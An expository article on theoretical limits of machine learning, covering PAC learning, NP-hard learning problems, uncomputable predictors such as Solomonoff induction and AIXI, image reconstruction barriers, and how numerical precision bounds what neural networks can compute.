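# Computational limits on learning agents: numerical encoding, memory, time and NP-hard subproblems

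## What a computational limit on learning is

A learning program runs on a computer with finite resources. The computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, has limited memory, and can perform only so many operations before someone needs the answer. Computational limits on learning are theorems about what a program cannot learn, or cannot do with what it has learned, within those bounds. The subject took shape in the 1980s, when computer scientists combined the statistics of sampling with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem needs.

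People now cite these theorems in arguments about what neural networks can eventually do, and the arguments often confuse three questions: whether a given kind of system can represent the function at all, whether a learner can find it from data, and whether a machine can then compute it quickly enough to be useful.

### Learning to a stated error and confidence

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default, an example from Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. For each past borrower, the bank has a record of twenty yes-or-no features (owns a home, has other debts) and a label for whether the person defaulted. These labelled records are the training data. A learner is a program that takes in the training data and outputs a rule for new borrowers. It picks the rule from a hypothesis class, the set of rules it can choose from. One simple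 class contains all the conjunctions, which are rules that join conditions with AND, such as "has other debts AND does not own a home".

The standard definition of successful learning comes from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The learner receives examples drawn at random from a distribution that can be anything and that it need not know. With high probability, it must output a rule that is right on most new cases from the same distribution. "Most" is set by ε, the error rate the user will tolerate, and "high" by δ, the tolerated chance that an unlucky sample leads the learner to a rule with a higher error rate. Valiant also required the learner's running time to grow only moderately with the size of the problem. Later writers named the scheme "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

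How much data does this take? If the true rule belongs to a finite class H, then

m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

random examples are enough, in the sense that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in H that fits all m of them has error at most ε. For the bank, each of the twenty features can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives 532 records. The proof is short. A bad rule, one with error above 5%, fits a single random record with probability below 0.95, so it fits all 532 with probability below 0.95⁵³², roughly 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Multiply by the 3.5 billion rules that might be bad, and the chance that any bad rule survives is about half a percent.

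The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a few hundred records can be enough to choose among billions of rules. For infinite classes, size is measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. But the guarantee no longer holds if future borrowers come from a different distribution than past ones, which Aaronson considers the model's most serious drawback. The guarantee also applies only to a rule that somebody has already found, and finding one may take an immense amount of computation.

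### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

Proving that no program can do something quickly requires a definition of a program. Alan Turing provided one in 1936 by describing an imaginary machine with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step, the machine uses its current state and the symbol under the head to look up in the table which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The running time is the number of steps, and the memory is the number of cells used. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), Turing found that extra working memory or more sophisticated steps would make such a machine run more smoothly but would not let it compute any additional functions.

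Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time on inputs of size n stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, counts as inefficient. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Aaronson concedes that the convention can mislead in extreme cases, since a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The convention has lasted because it usually matches practical experience, and because almost no detail of the machine's design affects whether a problem counts as efficiently solvable.

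P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it has a quick way to find one. Satisfiability is the classic member. Take the formula

(x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR NOT x₃)

and ask whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes all three clauses true. Setting x₁ and x₃ true and x₂ false fails on the last clause. Switching x₁ to false repairs it, and one pass through the clauses confirms the solution. With three variables there are only eight assignments to try (each clause here rules out one, so five of them work). With a hundred variables, a computer that tested a billion assignments a second would need some forty trillion years to go through them all. Cleverer methods than exhaustive search exist, but nobody has one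 that runs in polynomial time on every formula.

A reduction is a translation that turns a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. OECS gives the example that a fast way to tell whether a subway network has a route visiting every station exactly once would also give a fast way to tell whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and vice versa. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete, and satisfiability and three-colouring are both NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for either would mean that every problem in NP is also in P.

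Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. In the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), dated 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP and that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine". There has been rapid progress on related questions. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in late November of Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that, a month earlier, the two companies' AI systems had refuted ETH and SETH, two hypotheses about how long solving satisfiability must take. The new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial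 time.

### When finding a rule is NP-hard

Finding the rule is easy when it is a conjunction. The learner starts with every possible condition and its opposite, then removes each one that any borrower who defaulted fails to meet. The remaining conditions together fit the data if any conjunction does.

Suppose the bank now considers slightly richer rules, called 3-term DNF formulas, which join three conjunctions with OR. A borrower then counts as risky by meeting any one of three profiles. There are at most 3⁶⁰ such rules on twenty features, and the formula for m gives 1,411 records, less than three times as many as before, but the computation changes far more. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) showed that a fast learner for these rules could be used to solve three-colouring quickly.

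Their reduction is simple enough to do by hand for a map of four countries in which 1, 2 and 3 all border one another and 4 borders only 3. Each country has a feature and a positive example, with a 0 in that country's place and 1s elsewhere: 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110. Each border has a negative example, with 0s in the places of both neighbours: 0011, 0101, 1001, 1100. Countries 1 and 4 can be coloured red, 2 blue and 3 green. Each colour yields a conjunction that requires a 1 for every country *not* of that colour, so the three profiles are (x₂ AND x₃), (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) and (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄). Joined by OR, they accept all four positive examples and reject all four negative ones.

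Any three-profile rule that fits the examples also gives a three-colouring of the map, in which each country is coloured by a profile that its positive example meets. If two neighbours shared a profile, that profile could place no condition on either of their features, so it would wrongly accept the negative example for their border. A fitting rule therefore exists exactly when the map has a three-colouring. A PAC learner must find such a rule if it receives these eight examples with equal probability and is required to keep its error below one in eight, because a single mistake gives an error of one in eight.

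All this assumes proper learning, in which the learner must answer with a rule of the same form as the target. Improper learning allows any form of output, and here it lets the bank learn in polynomial time. Chan (2019), in *Proper vs Improper Learning*, starts from the fact that OR distributes over AND, so any three-profile rule can be rewritten as an AND of clauses, each an OR of three conditions, one from each profile. On twenty features there are at most 40³ = 64,000 such clauses. A learner can list them all, remove every clause that some defaulter violates, and output the AND of the rest. This method needs more data because the larger class contains up to 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ rules. The same formula now gives about 887,000 records, whereas 1,411 would have been enough for a learner with unlimited time.

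### Too little data, too little computation

Some limits on learning don't depend on computing time, so a faster computer doesn't remove them. For example, twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 possible records. If the hypothesis class contains every function of those features, a learner that has seen the labels of half the records has no information about the labels of the other half, because for every function that fits the data and labels an unseen record 1, another fits the data and labels it 0.

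Cryptography provides an example of the opposite case. If the function to be learned is one bit of the output of a cipher with a 128-bit key, there are 2¹²⁸ candidate functions, one per key, and the PAC formula gives about 1,870 examples as enough to identify the function to within 5% error. A learner with unlimited time could try every key. But if the cipher is good, no fast learner can predict its output, whatever form the predictor takes, because a program that did so would have broken the cipher. Valiant argued in the 1984 paper that if there are good ciphers that are easy to compute, then some easy-to-compute functions are not learnable.

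Both this result and the one about three-profile rules are conditional bounds, which hold only if an unproved hypothesis is true. This result depends on the security of some cipher. The three-profile result depends on R ≠ NP, a version of P ≠ NP that lets algorithms flip coins. Pitt and Valiant point out that some such hypothesis is unavoidable. If P = NP, a learner could draw enough examples and then quickly find a rule that fits them, so most reasonable classes would be learnable. The bound for the class of all functions is unconditional because it rests on counting alone. One can also prove unconditional bounds by restricting the learner to a particular method.

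A worst-case bound shows that *some* inputs of each size are hard, but not that typical inputs are. NP-hardness is a bound of this kind. An average-case bound shows that inputs drawn from a stated distribution are hard. OECS illustrates the difference with Tetris, some questions about which are NP-hard. The proof translates logic puzzles into block sequences built to be hard, so it is little guide to how well a player can do with the random blocks of an actual game. Likewise, Pitt and Valiant's hard examples come from maps, and the proof gives no reason to think that bank customers resemble them. Average-case bounds would be more informative about practice, but they are much harder to prove and require specifying a distribution.

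### Parity, networks and transformers

Parity functions will serve as a test case throughout. A parity function has a secret subset of the input positions. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose the input has four bits and the secret positions are 1 and 3. On input 1011, the first and third bits are both 1. Two is even, so the output is 0. The fourth bit doesn't affect the output because it is outside the subset.

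A neural network is a function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units form layers, and each layer's outputs are the inputs to the next. Two units are enough to compute the parity above. Let s be the sum of bits 1 and 3. One unit computes max(0, s), the other computes max(0, s − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second, which gives 0, 1, 0 for s = 0, 1, 2.

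Gradient descent sets the weights of a large network automatically. It starts with random weights and measures the error on training examples with a formula called the loss. For each weight, it calculates a slope, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then changes slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats. For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts w·x, where w = 1, x = 2 and the correct answer is 6. It predicts 2, so the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training a large model repeats this for billions of weights at once.

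A transformer is the kind of network used in today's language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer has an operation called attention, which passes information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It compares each query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, which gives scores for taking a weighted average of the values. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. For a text of n tokens, attention makes on the order of n² comparisons, and the number of layers does not depend on n.

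The three questions can have different answers for the same function. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, note that a network with a single hidden layer of 3d/2 units can represent any parity on d bits. They trained a network several times wider than that, with the secret subset chosen at random. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. So the answer to the first question is yes and, for this learner, the answer to the second is no. By the PAC formula, 508 examples determine a 30-bit parity to within 5% error, so a lack of data does not explain the failure. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, recovers the secret subset, so computers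 can do the task and the failure is specific to gradient training from a random start.

Parity is hard to learn, but most of what people train networks on is not like it. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) notes that deep networks can express any function that a computer can run efficiently, and that learning these networks is hard in general, yet training on real data succeeds. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) infer from this, in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, that practical targets must have some property that parity lacks, and that an account of training that would work equally well for every target cannot be right.

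A learner can also fail on the third question alone. Suppose it has formulas labelled 0 or 1 and two candidate rules: "1 if the formula is satisfiable" and "1 if it has an even number of clauses". Counting clauses is quick, so as soon as a label doesn't match the clause-counting rule, the learner knows the first rule is correct. It can write that rule as a few lines of code that try every assignment. On a new formula with a hundred variables, that code would still be running after forty trillion years, and if P ≠ NP, no program for this rule is fast on every formula.

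## Learning problems that no computer can solve

A program that tries every assignment to a hundred variables would run for trillions of years, but it would eventually stop with the right answer. For some problems, no program is guaranteed to stop with the right answer on every input. A function is computable if a single program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps and outputs the function's value. Otherwise the function is uncomputable, and extra time or memory does not help.

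### The halting problem

The standard example of a problem that no computer can solve is deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. A second program, D, could then take the text of any program p, run H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text, and do the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output yes, so D loops forever. If D loops forever, H must have output no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

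Half of the problem is still solvable, since a computer can run p and report when it stops. But while p is still running, there is no general way to know when it is safe to give up waiting.

Uncomputability also applies only to infinite families of questions. For a yes-or-no question about one particular program, either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Similarly, a correct lookup table exists for any finite list of questions, even if nobody knows its entries.

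### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that would learn any computable pattern. The data are a sequence of bits, and the hypotheses are all the programs that print bits. A program of length ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (The programming language is one in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.) The weight of a sequence x is

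M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

If some program of length ℓ prints the actual sequence, the weight this predictor gives the data so far never falls below 2^−ℓ. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability below one half, that weight falls by more than half, so this happens fewer than ℓ times. For a pattern that a 1,000-bit program produces, the predictor gives the wrong bit the higher probability fewer than 1,000 times in an endless sequence.

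The same guarantee shows that no program can calculate the predictions. If a program could calculate them to any desired accuracy, a second program could use it to print a sequence, choosing at each step a bit whose predicted probability is below 0.6. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. The second program has a finite length ℓ, so the weight of its output would have to stay above 2^−ℓ. But the weight shrinks to less than 0.6 of its previous value at every step, so it eventually falls below 2^−ℓ.

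A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight to a running total whenever the program's output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can calculate how far away it still is, because a short program that has printed nothing yet may run forever without printing anything or may be about to print x.

The predictions are ratios of such totals, so they can move in either direction. Suppose that after a million steps the programs that continue the data with 0 weigh 0.010 in total and those that continue it with 1 weigh 0.002. The prediction for 0 is then 83%. If a six-bit program now continues the data with 1, it adds 1/64 to the second total, and the prediction for 0 drops to 36%. The predictions eventually settle, but they have no error bound at any stage.

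Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) extends the idea to an agent that acts. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward. AIXI takes every program that could have produced its whole history, weights each by 2^−ℓ as before, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that its later actions will also be the best ones. Since this calculation contains Solomonoff's sum, AIXI is uncomputable as well. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that in general no program can find AIXI's exact choices, even if it is allowed to revise its guesses before eventually settling on an answer. The difficulty arises because two actions may be tied or almost tied. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem.

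Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. It first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates the reward it will earn. Then, before each action, it runs every program that has such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. Judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that has a short enough proof. It needs on the order of t·2^l steps per action, and the initial proof search takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. With l = 1,000, enough for a program of 125 characters, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹.

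### Classes that no program can learn

Solomonoff induction, whose hypothesis class contains every program, is uncomputable, but much smaller classes can also be impossible for a computer to learn. If a learner can be any mathematical function from samples to rules, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Valiant's version of PAC learning requires the learner to be a program that runs in polynomial time. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) places computable PAC learning, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, between these two. In computable PAC learning, the learner must be a program that stops on every sample and outputs its rule as a program, but its running time is not limited.

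Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, retells an earlier example in which all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each program i has a corresponding rule i. Rule i labels the number 2i with a 1. It also labels 2i + 1 with a 1 if program i stops when run on its own number, and it labels everything else 0. Each rule is trivial to compute once written down, and the class has a VC dimension of only 1. If a proper learner sees only the example "2i has label 1", repeated as often as it needs, it must output rule i, the only rule that fits. Running that rule on 2i + 1 then shows whether program i stops, so a proper learner for this class would solve the halting problem.

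Improper learning helps here, as it did for the bank. If the learner can output any rule that labels at most two numbers with a 1, it can compare all the relevant candidates on the sample and pick the best without knowing which programs stop.

That remedy does not always work, as Sterkenburg proved with a class that Agarwal and colleagues had suspected was unlearnable. The inputs are programs, and each rule has a deadline of s steps. The rule labels a program 1 if the program stops by the deadline when run on its own number, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can evaluate such a rule by running the program for s steps. The VC dimension is again 1, because a rule that labels one program 1 also labels every program that stops sooner 1.

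If every label in the data is correct, a program can try the deadlines s = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one fits. But the definition also covers noisy data, for which the learner must come close to the best rule in the class. If one label is wrong, there may be no deadline that fits, in which case the search never ends.

A cleverer computable learner would also fail. Suppose one could use m examples to get its error below one eighth with probability above six sevenths. Given any 2m programs, the learner sees at most half of them, so it must miss this target on some labelling of the full set. A computer can find such a labelling by testing them all, using a procedure we call B. No deadline produces the labelling that B finds, since otherwise the learner would have succeeded on it. But a standard theorem about self-reference lets us write 2m programs that each contain a description of the whole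 group. Each program runs B on the group, stops if B gives it the label 1, and loops forever if B gives it the label 0. A late enough deadline then produces the labelling that B found, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that no deadline does.

*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which a program can learn a class. If a class has VC dimension k, then for any k + 1 inputs there is a labelling that no rule in the class produces. A program can learn the class, properly or improperly, exactly when, for some k, a program can find such a labelling for any k + 1 inputs. In the deadline class, the impossible labelling of two programs includes the slower and excludes the faster, so finding it requires knowing which stops first. The paper also constructs a class that a program can learn properly, but only with a number of examples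 that grows faster than any computable function of the accuracy, so nobody could work out in advance how much data to collect.

These classes all encode the halting problem in their labels using a numbering of programs. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) suggests that such a numbering is necessary. Under mild assumptions, including that a program can list the rules, any learnable class whose definition does not depend on an arbitrary numbering of programs is learnable by a program. So the theorems separate two definitions of learning, but they give little reason to expect an ordinary prediction task to be uncomputable.

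### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a problem whose learnability is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove either that a learner exists or that none does. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes undecidable learnability in its survey of theorems that limit AI.

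In this problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees a random sample and must name a finite set of points that contains nearly all the probability.

If the points were whole numbers, this would be easy, because the learner could output every number up to the largest one in the sample. With 90 random draws, the chance that more than 5% of the probability lies above the largest is below 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. This method fails for real numbers because the answer has to be finite and infinitely many real numbers lie below the largest one seen. Whether any other function succeeds depends on how many real numbers there are. Such a function exists if the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the reals. But the axioms also allow infinitely many sizes in between,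 and then no such function exists.

One objection is that this theorem does not concern computers, because its learner is an arbitrary function on a continuum, which need not be possible to write down. A computer stores each input as a finite string of bits. If all such strings are numbered, the learner can succeed by choosing every string up to the highest-numbered one it has seen. Ben-David and colleagues also traced the problem to defining learning in terms of functions instead of algorithms, and this helped motivate computable PAC learning.

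Even when programs are required, some questions about learnability remain independent of ZFC. Sterkenburg describes a class, due to Matthias Caro, whose VC dimension is finite exactly when ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this class is learnable. Sterkenburg also showed that there are infinitely many such cases if ZFC proves only true statements of arithmetic. If ZFC could prove or refute learnability in every case, a program could decide learnability by searching through all proofs, but no program can decide it for broad families of classes. These undecided statements are about what particular programs do, and they don't depend on how many real numbers there are.

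### Computing with real numbers

So far the inputs have mostly been whole numbers, but measurements such as temperature or pixel brightness are usually modelled as real numbers. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) extends computable PAC learning to real-valued inputs. A computer cannot store infinitely many digits, so it has to work with approximations of these inputs.

A real number is computable if some program, given any k, outputs a fraction within 2^−k of it. √2 and π are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are more real numbers than programs. A function on the real numbers is computable if a program can approximate its value to any requested accuracy, reading the input as accurately as it needs to. Squaring, for example, is computable. For x between 0 and 1, a program can find x² to within 0.001 by reading x to within 0.0004.

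A function that jumps cannot always be computed from the digits of its input. Let f(x) be 1 if x is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If x is exactly 0, every digit is zero, but no finite number of digits can rule out a nonzero digit later. The problem remains even when x is a computable number. Let x be 2^−q if a certain program stops at step q, and 0 if it never stops. Running the program for k steps gives x to within 2^−k, but computing f(x) would mean deciding whether the program ever stops.

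### Images that no program can reconstruct

A medical scanner records measurements, and a computer must reconstruct an image from them. The usual model is y = Ax + e, where y is the list of measurements, A is a matrix that describes the scanner, x is the list of unknown pixel values and e is noise. There are fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit. Basis pursuit, a popular way to choose among them, picks the image with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values among those that match the measurements to within a tolerance ε. A variant called the lasso minimizes this sum plus the mismatch.

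Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) proved in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* that no program can solve these problems in general. For tolerances below 1/4, any program that takes a scanner matrix and its measurements as input will be at least 1/4 away from the correct basis-pursuit solution on some problem. For the lasso, this minimum distance is 1/8. The result holds whenever there are fewer measurements than pixels, and for any method the program uses to find the image, including a trained neural network.

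The proof uses a scanner that takes a single measurement, and an image of two pixels is enough to show how it works. The solution is the image with the least total brightness that matches the measurement to within a tolerance, so all the brightness goes on the pixel to which the scanner is more sensitive. If the measurement is 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and the sensitivities to the two pixels are 1.001 and 1, the solution is (0.899, 0). Swapping the sensitivities changes it to (0, 0.899). If both sensitivities are 1, then (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and every blend of them are equally good. A program that cannot determine which sensitivity is larger might output the midpoint, (0.45, 0.45), but that is about 0.64 away from both (0.899, 0) and (0, 0.899).

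Any program p defines a scanner whose second sensitivity is 1 and whose first is 1 + 2^−q if p stops at step q, or exactly 1 if p never stops. Running p for enough steps gives the first sensitivity to any desired accuracy. Suppose the reconstruction method returns (0, 0.9) when the sensitivities are equal. Then the brightness is on the first pixel if p stops and on the second if it doesn't, so a good enough approximation to the image would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. If the method breaks ties the other way, swapping the two pixels gives the same contradiction.

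A bigger computer does not help, because the proof already covers computers with unlimited resources. *Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) describes the Turing machine as "perfect digital hardware", with unlimited storage, computing power and energy, which never makes an arithmetical error and only has to finish in finitely many steps. A machine that reads thirty digits can separate sensitivities that agree in the first sixteen, but not those that agree in the first thirty. Methods that improve an image step by step face the same barrier. They may well converge on the right answer, but Boche and colleagues showed that no program can determine when to stop them with a guaranteed error. They note that an idealized analog machine that handles exact real numbers can avoid the barrier. The barrier returns if such a machine receives only approximate inputs.

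The theorem is a worst-case bound for a single program that must handle every scanner of a given size, so a program for one particular scanner may do better. In the two-pixel example, the wrong image is also almost as good by the standard basis pursuit uses, which is lowest total brightness. With sensitivities 1.001 and 1, the correct image has a total brightness of 0.899 and the wrong one 0.900. Lee and colleagues found that in several other optimization problems, too, a program can calculate the best achievable value but not a choice that achieves it. And one measurement with nearly equal sensitivities contains almost no information about which pixel is bright, so even the correct basis pursuit image would be a poor guide to the patient.

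Boche and colleagues show that the failure persists even on a set of problems that are all well-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the solution. But they measure change by comparing the *nearest* members of two sets of solutions. At a tie, the set contains both extremes, so the measure does not register the jump from one pixel to the other.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can train

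Training a network to reconstruct images runs into a similar barrier. In *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) report that in some cases a network exists that is both accurate and stable (small disturbances in the input don't ruin its output), but no algorithm can train it.

A suitable network can exist even when no algorithm can reliably find it, much as in the halting problem. Every program either halts or runs forever, but no algorithm can correctly determine which for all programs. Similarly, for each set of training data there is a network that gives the right images, but the training algorithm receives only approximations of the data, to whatever accuracy it requests. Near a tie between networks, two problems that need very different ones can be indistinguishable at every accuracy the algorithm has requested so far. Letting the algorithm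 make random choices does not remove this limit.

The full theorem in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* distinguishes three levels of accuracy. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which good networks exist, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can train a network that is correct to K digits with a probability above one half. For the same problems, some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but any algorithm that does so may need arbitrarily large amounts of training data. Some algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data.

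So the barrier can be at the third digit, where it would spoil an image, or at the twentieth, where nobody would notice. The theorem shows that such problems exist at every level, but not where the barrier is for a particular hospital scanner. However, *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), which reviews this line of work, notes that an algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network under certain conditions, for example when a scanner records a sparse selection of an image's spatial frequencies, as in MRI.

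### What rounding restores and what it loses

One objection to these results is that real computers do not work with real numbers. They quantize, rounding every value to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 0.001. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) addresses this objection, but first proves two further limits for real numbers. If a classifier sorts real-valued inputs into classes that touch, no program computes it exactly, for the same reason that no program computes the step function f above. Nor can any training algorithm recover every network with real-valued weights exactly from examples, although a program can match the training data to within any fixed error.

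Quantizing removes most of these barriers. If the inputs lie on a grid within fixed bounds, there are finitely many, so a lookup table can compute any classifier. If the weights are also on a grid, a program can take any training data that such a network produced and try one set of weights after another until it finds a network that reproduces the data exactly. Neither method is practical. Even for small grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the table would need about 10^1888 entries. Boche and colleagues point out that a network guaranteed only to match its training data may do no better on new cases than a stored copy of the data.

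The more basic difficulty is that a solution to the rounded problem may not solve the original one. Suppose the scanner's true sensitivities are 1.0001 and 1.0004, and the computer rounds both to 1.000. The computer can detect this exact tie and break it by a fixed rule, such as favouring the first pixel. It then outputs (0.9, 0), which correctly solves the rounded problem, but the solution to the original problem is close to (0, 0.9).

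A finer grid would fix this case, but others would remain. A program that flagged the inputs on which rounding substantially changes the answer would help, but Boche and colleagues proved that if the original function is uncomputable, no program can do this correctly for every input once the margin of error is small enough.

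## How many bits per number a network needs

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number in a computation. It affects both how accurate a network's output is and which functions the network can represent. A network of fixed size stores information in a fixed number of values while it runs, so its working memory depends on how many bits each value has.

### One number as unlimited memory

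A recurrent network feeds its units' outputs back in as inputs at the next step, so a fixed set of units can compute for as long as a task requires. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its weights are fractions and its arithmetic is exact. Each unit in their network adds up its weighted inputs and clips the total to between 0 and 1. By their count, 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program.

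A Turing machine's tape can grow without limit, but a network has a limited number of units, so Siegelmann and Sontag store the tape in the digits of two numbers, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the part to the right. In base 4, the digit 1 represents a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 represents a 1. If the symbols nearest the head are 1, 0, 1, the number q is 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375. To read the nearest symbol, a unit computes 4q − 2 = 1.4375 and clips it to 1. To remove that symbol, the network computes 4q − 3 = 0.4375, which is 0.13 in base 4 and represents the two remaining symbols. To add a symbol, it divides q by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4. Because the digits 0 and 2 never occur, numbers that begin with 1 stay below 0.5 and numbers that begin with 3 stay at or above 0.75. This gap allows a unit whose output changes gradually to distinguish the two cases.

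Each symbol takes up two bits, so a 64-bit number holds 32 symbols, and a million symbols need two million bits. Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues (1993), in *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation*, proved that networks with S bits of precision solve the same problems as Turing machines with S cells of memory, up to a constant factor in S, provided S is at least the length of the input. They note that hardware for fast arithmetic seldom handles more than 64 bits. At that precision, the 1,058 units hold a total of 67,712 bits. The network is then a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, and it will run out of memory on long enough inputs.

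A network whose weights can be any real numbers can do more than any Turing machine. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) shows that, given exponential time, such a network can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of bits, including the halting problem. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so digit i of one weight could record whether program i ever stops, and the network could remove digits one at a time until it reached the right one. In polynomial time, the network can do whatever polynomial-size circuits can. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that handles inputs of one length, and the weight lists a separate circuit for every length.

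No physical machine has such a weight. Its builder would already have to know the answers to the halting problem. Even if the right value occurred in nature by chance, reading its thousandth base-4 digit would require detecting differences of one part in 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², far below the noise in any device. Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights as a model of physical constants that nobody can measure exactly but that affect how a system behaves in the long run. They concede that fractional weights would produce the same behaviour over any finite time.

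The extra power also depends on the feedback loop, which extracts the digits one after another. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, studied networks with a fixed number of layers and no loops. For yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a somewhat larger network of simple threshold units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 can replace one with arbitrary real weights.

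### Counting to n takes about log n bits

Computers usually store fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, as a string of significant bits multiplied by a power of two. The format bfloat16, common in machine learning, has 8 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but not 257, which needs nine bits (100000001 in binary). The nearest available numbers are 256 and 258, and the usual rounding rule gives 256, so a counter that adds 1 at a time never gets past 256. FP16, another 16-bit format, has 11 significant bits, so the same counter stops at 2,048.

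A count from 0 to n has n + 1 possible values, and b bits can distinguish at most 2^b, so any encoding needs at least log₂(n + 1) bits. Counting to a million takes 20 bits, and each doubling of n takes one more. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to store a power of two, which extends the range (bfloat16 reaches about 3 × 10³⁸), but they cannot represent every whole number in that range.

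Transformers run into this limit when they average. Suppose an attention operation gives each of n tokens the weight 1/n, and the value is 1 at every comma and 0 elsewhere. The result is the number of commas divided by n. To tell 500 commas from 501 in a text of 1,000 tokens, the network must resolve a difference of 1/1,000, which again takes about log₂ n bits. Adding up the terms can also fail, because a bfloat16 total that grows by 1/1,024 at a time gets stuck at 0.25, for the same reason that the counter gets stuck at 256. Chips commonly keep such totals in 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant bits. With that many bits, the counter would not get stuck until 16,777,216.

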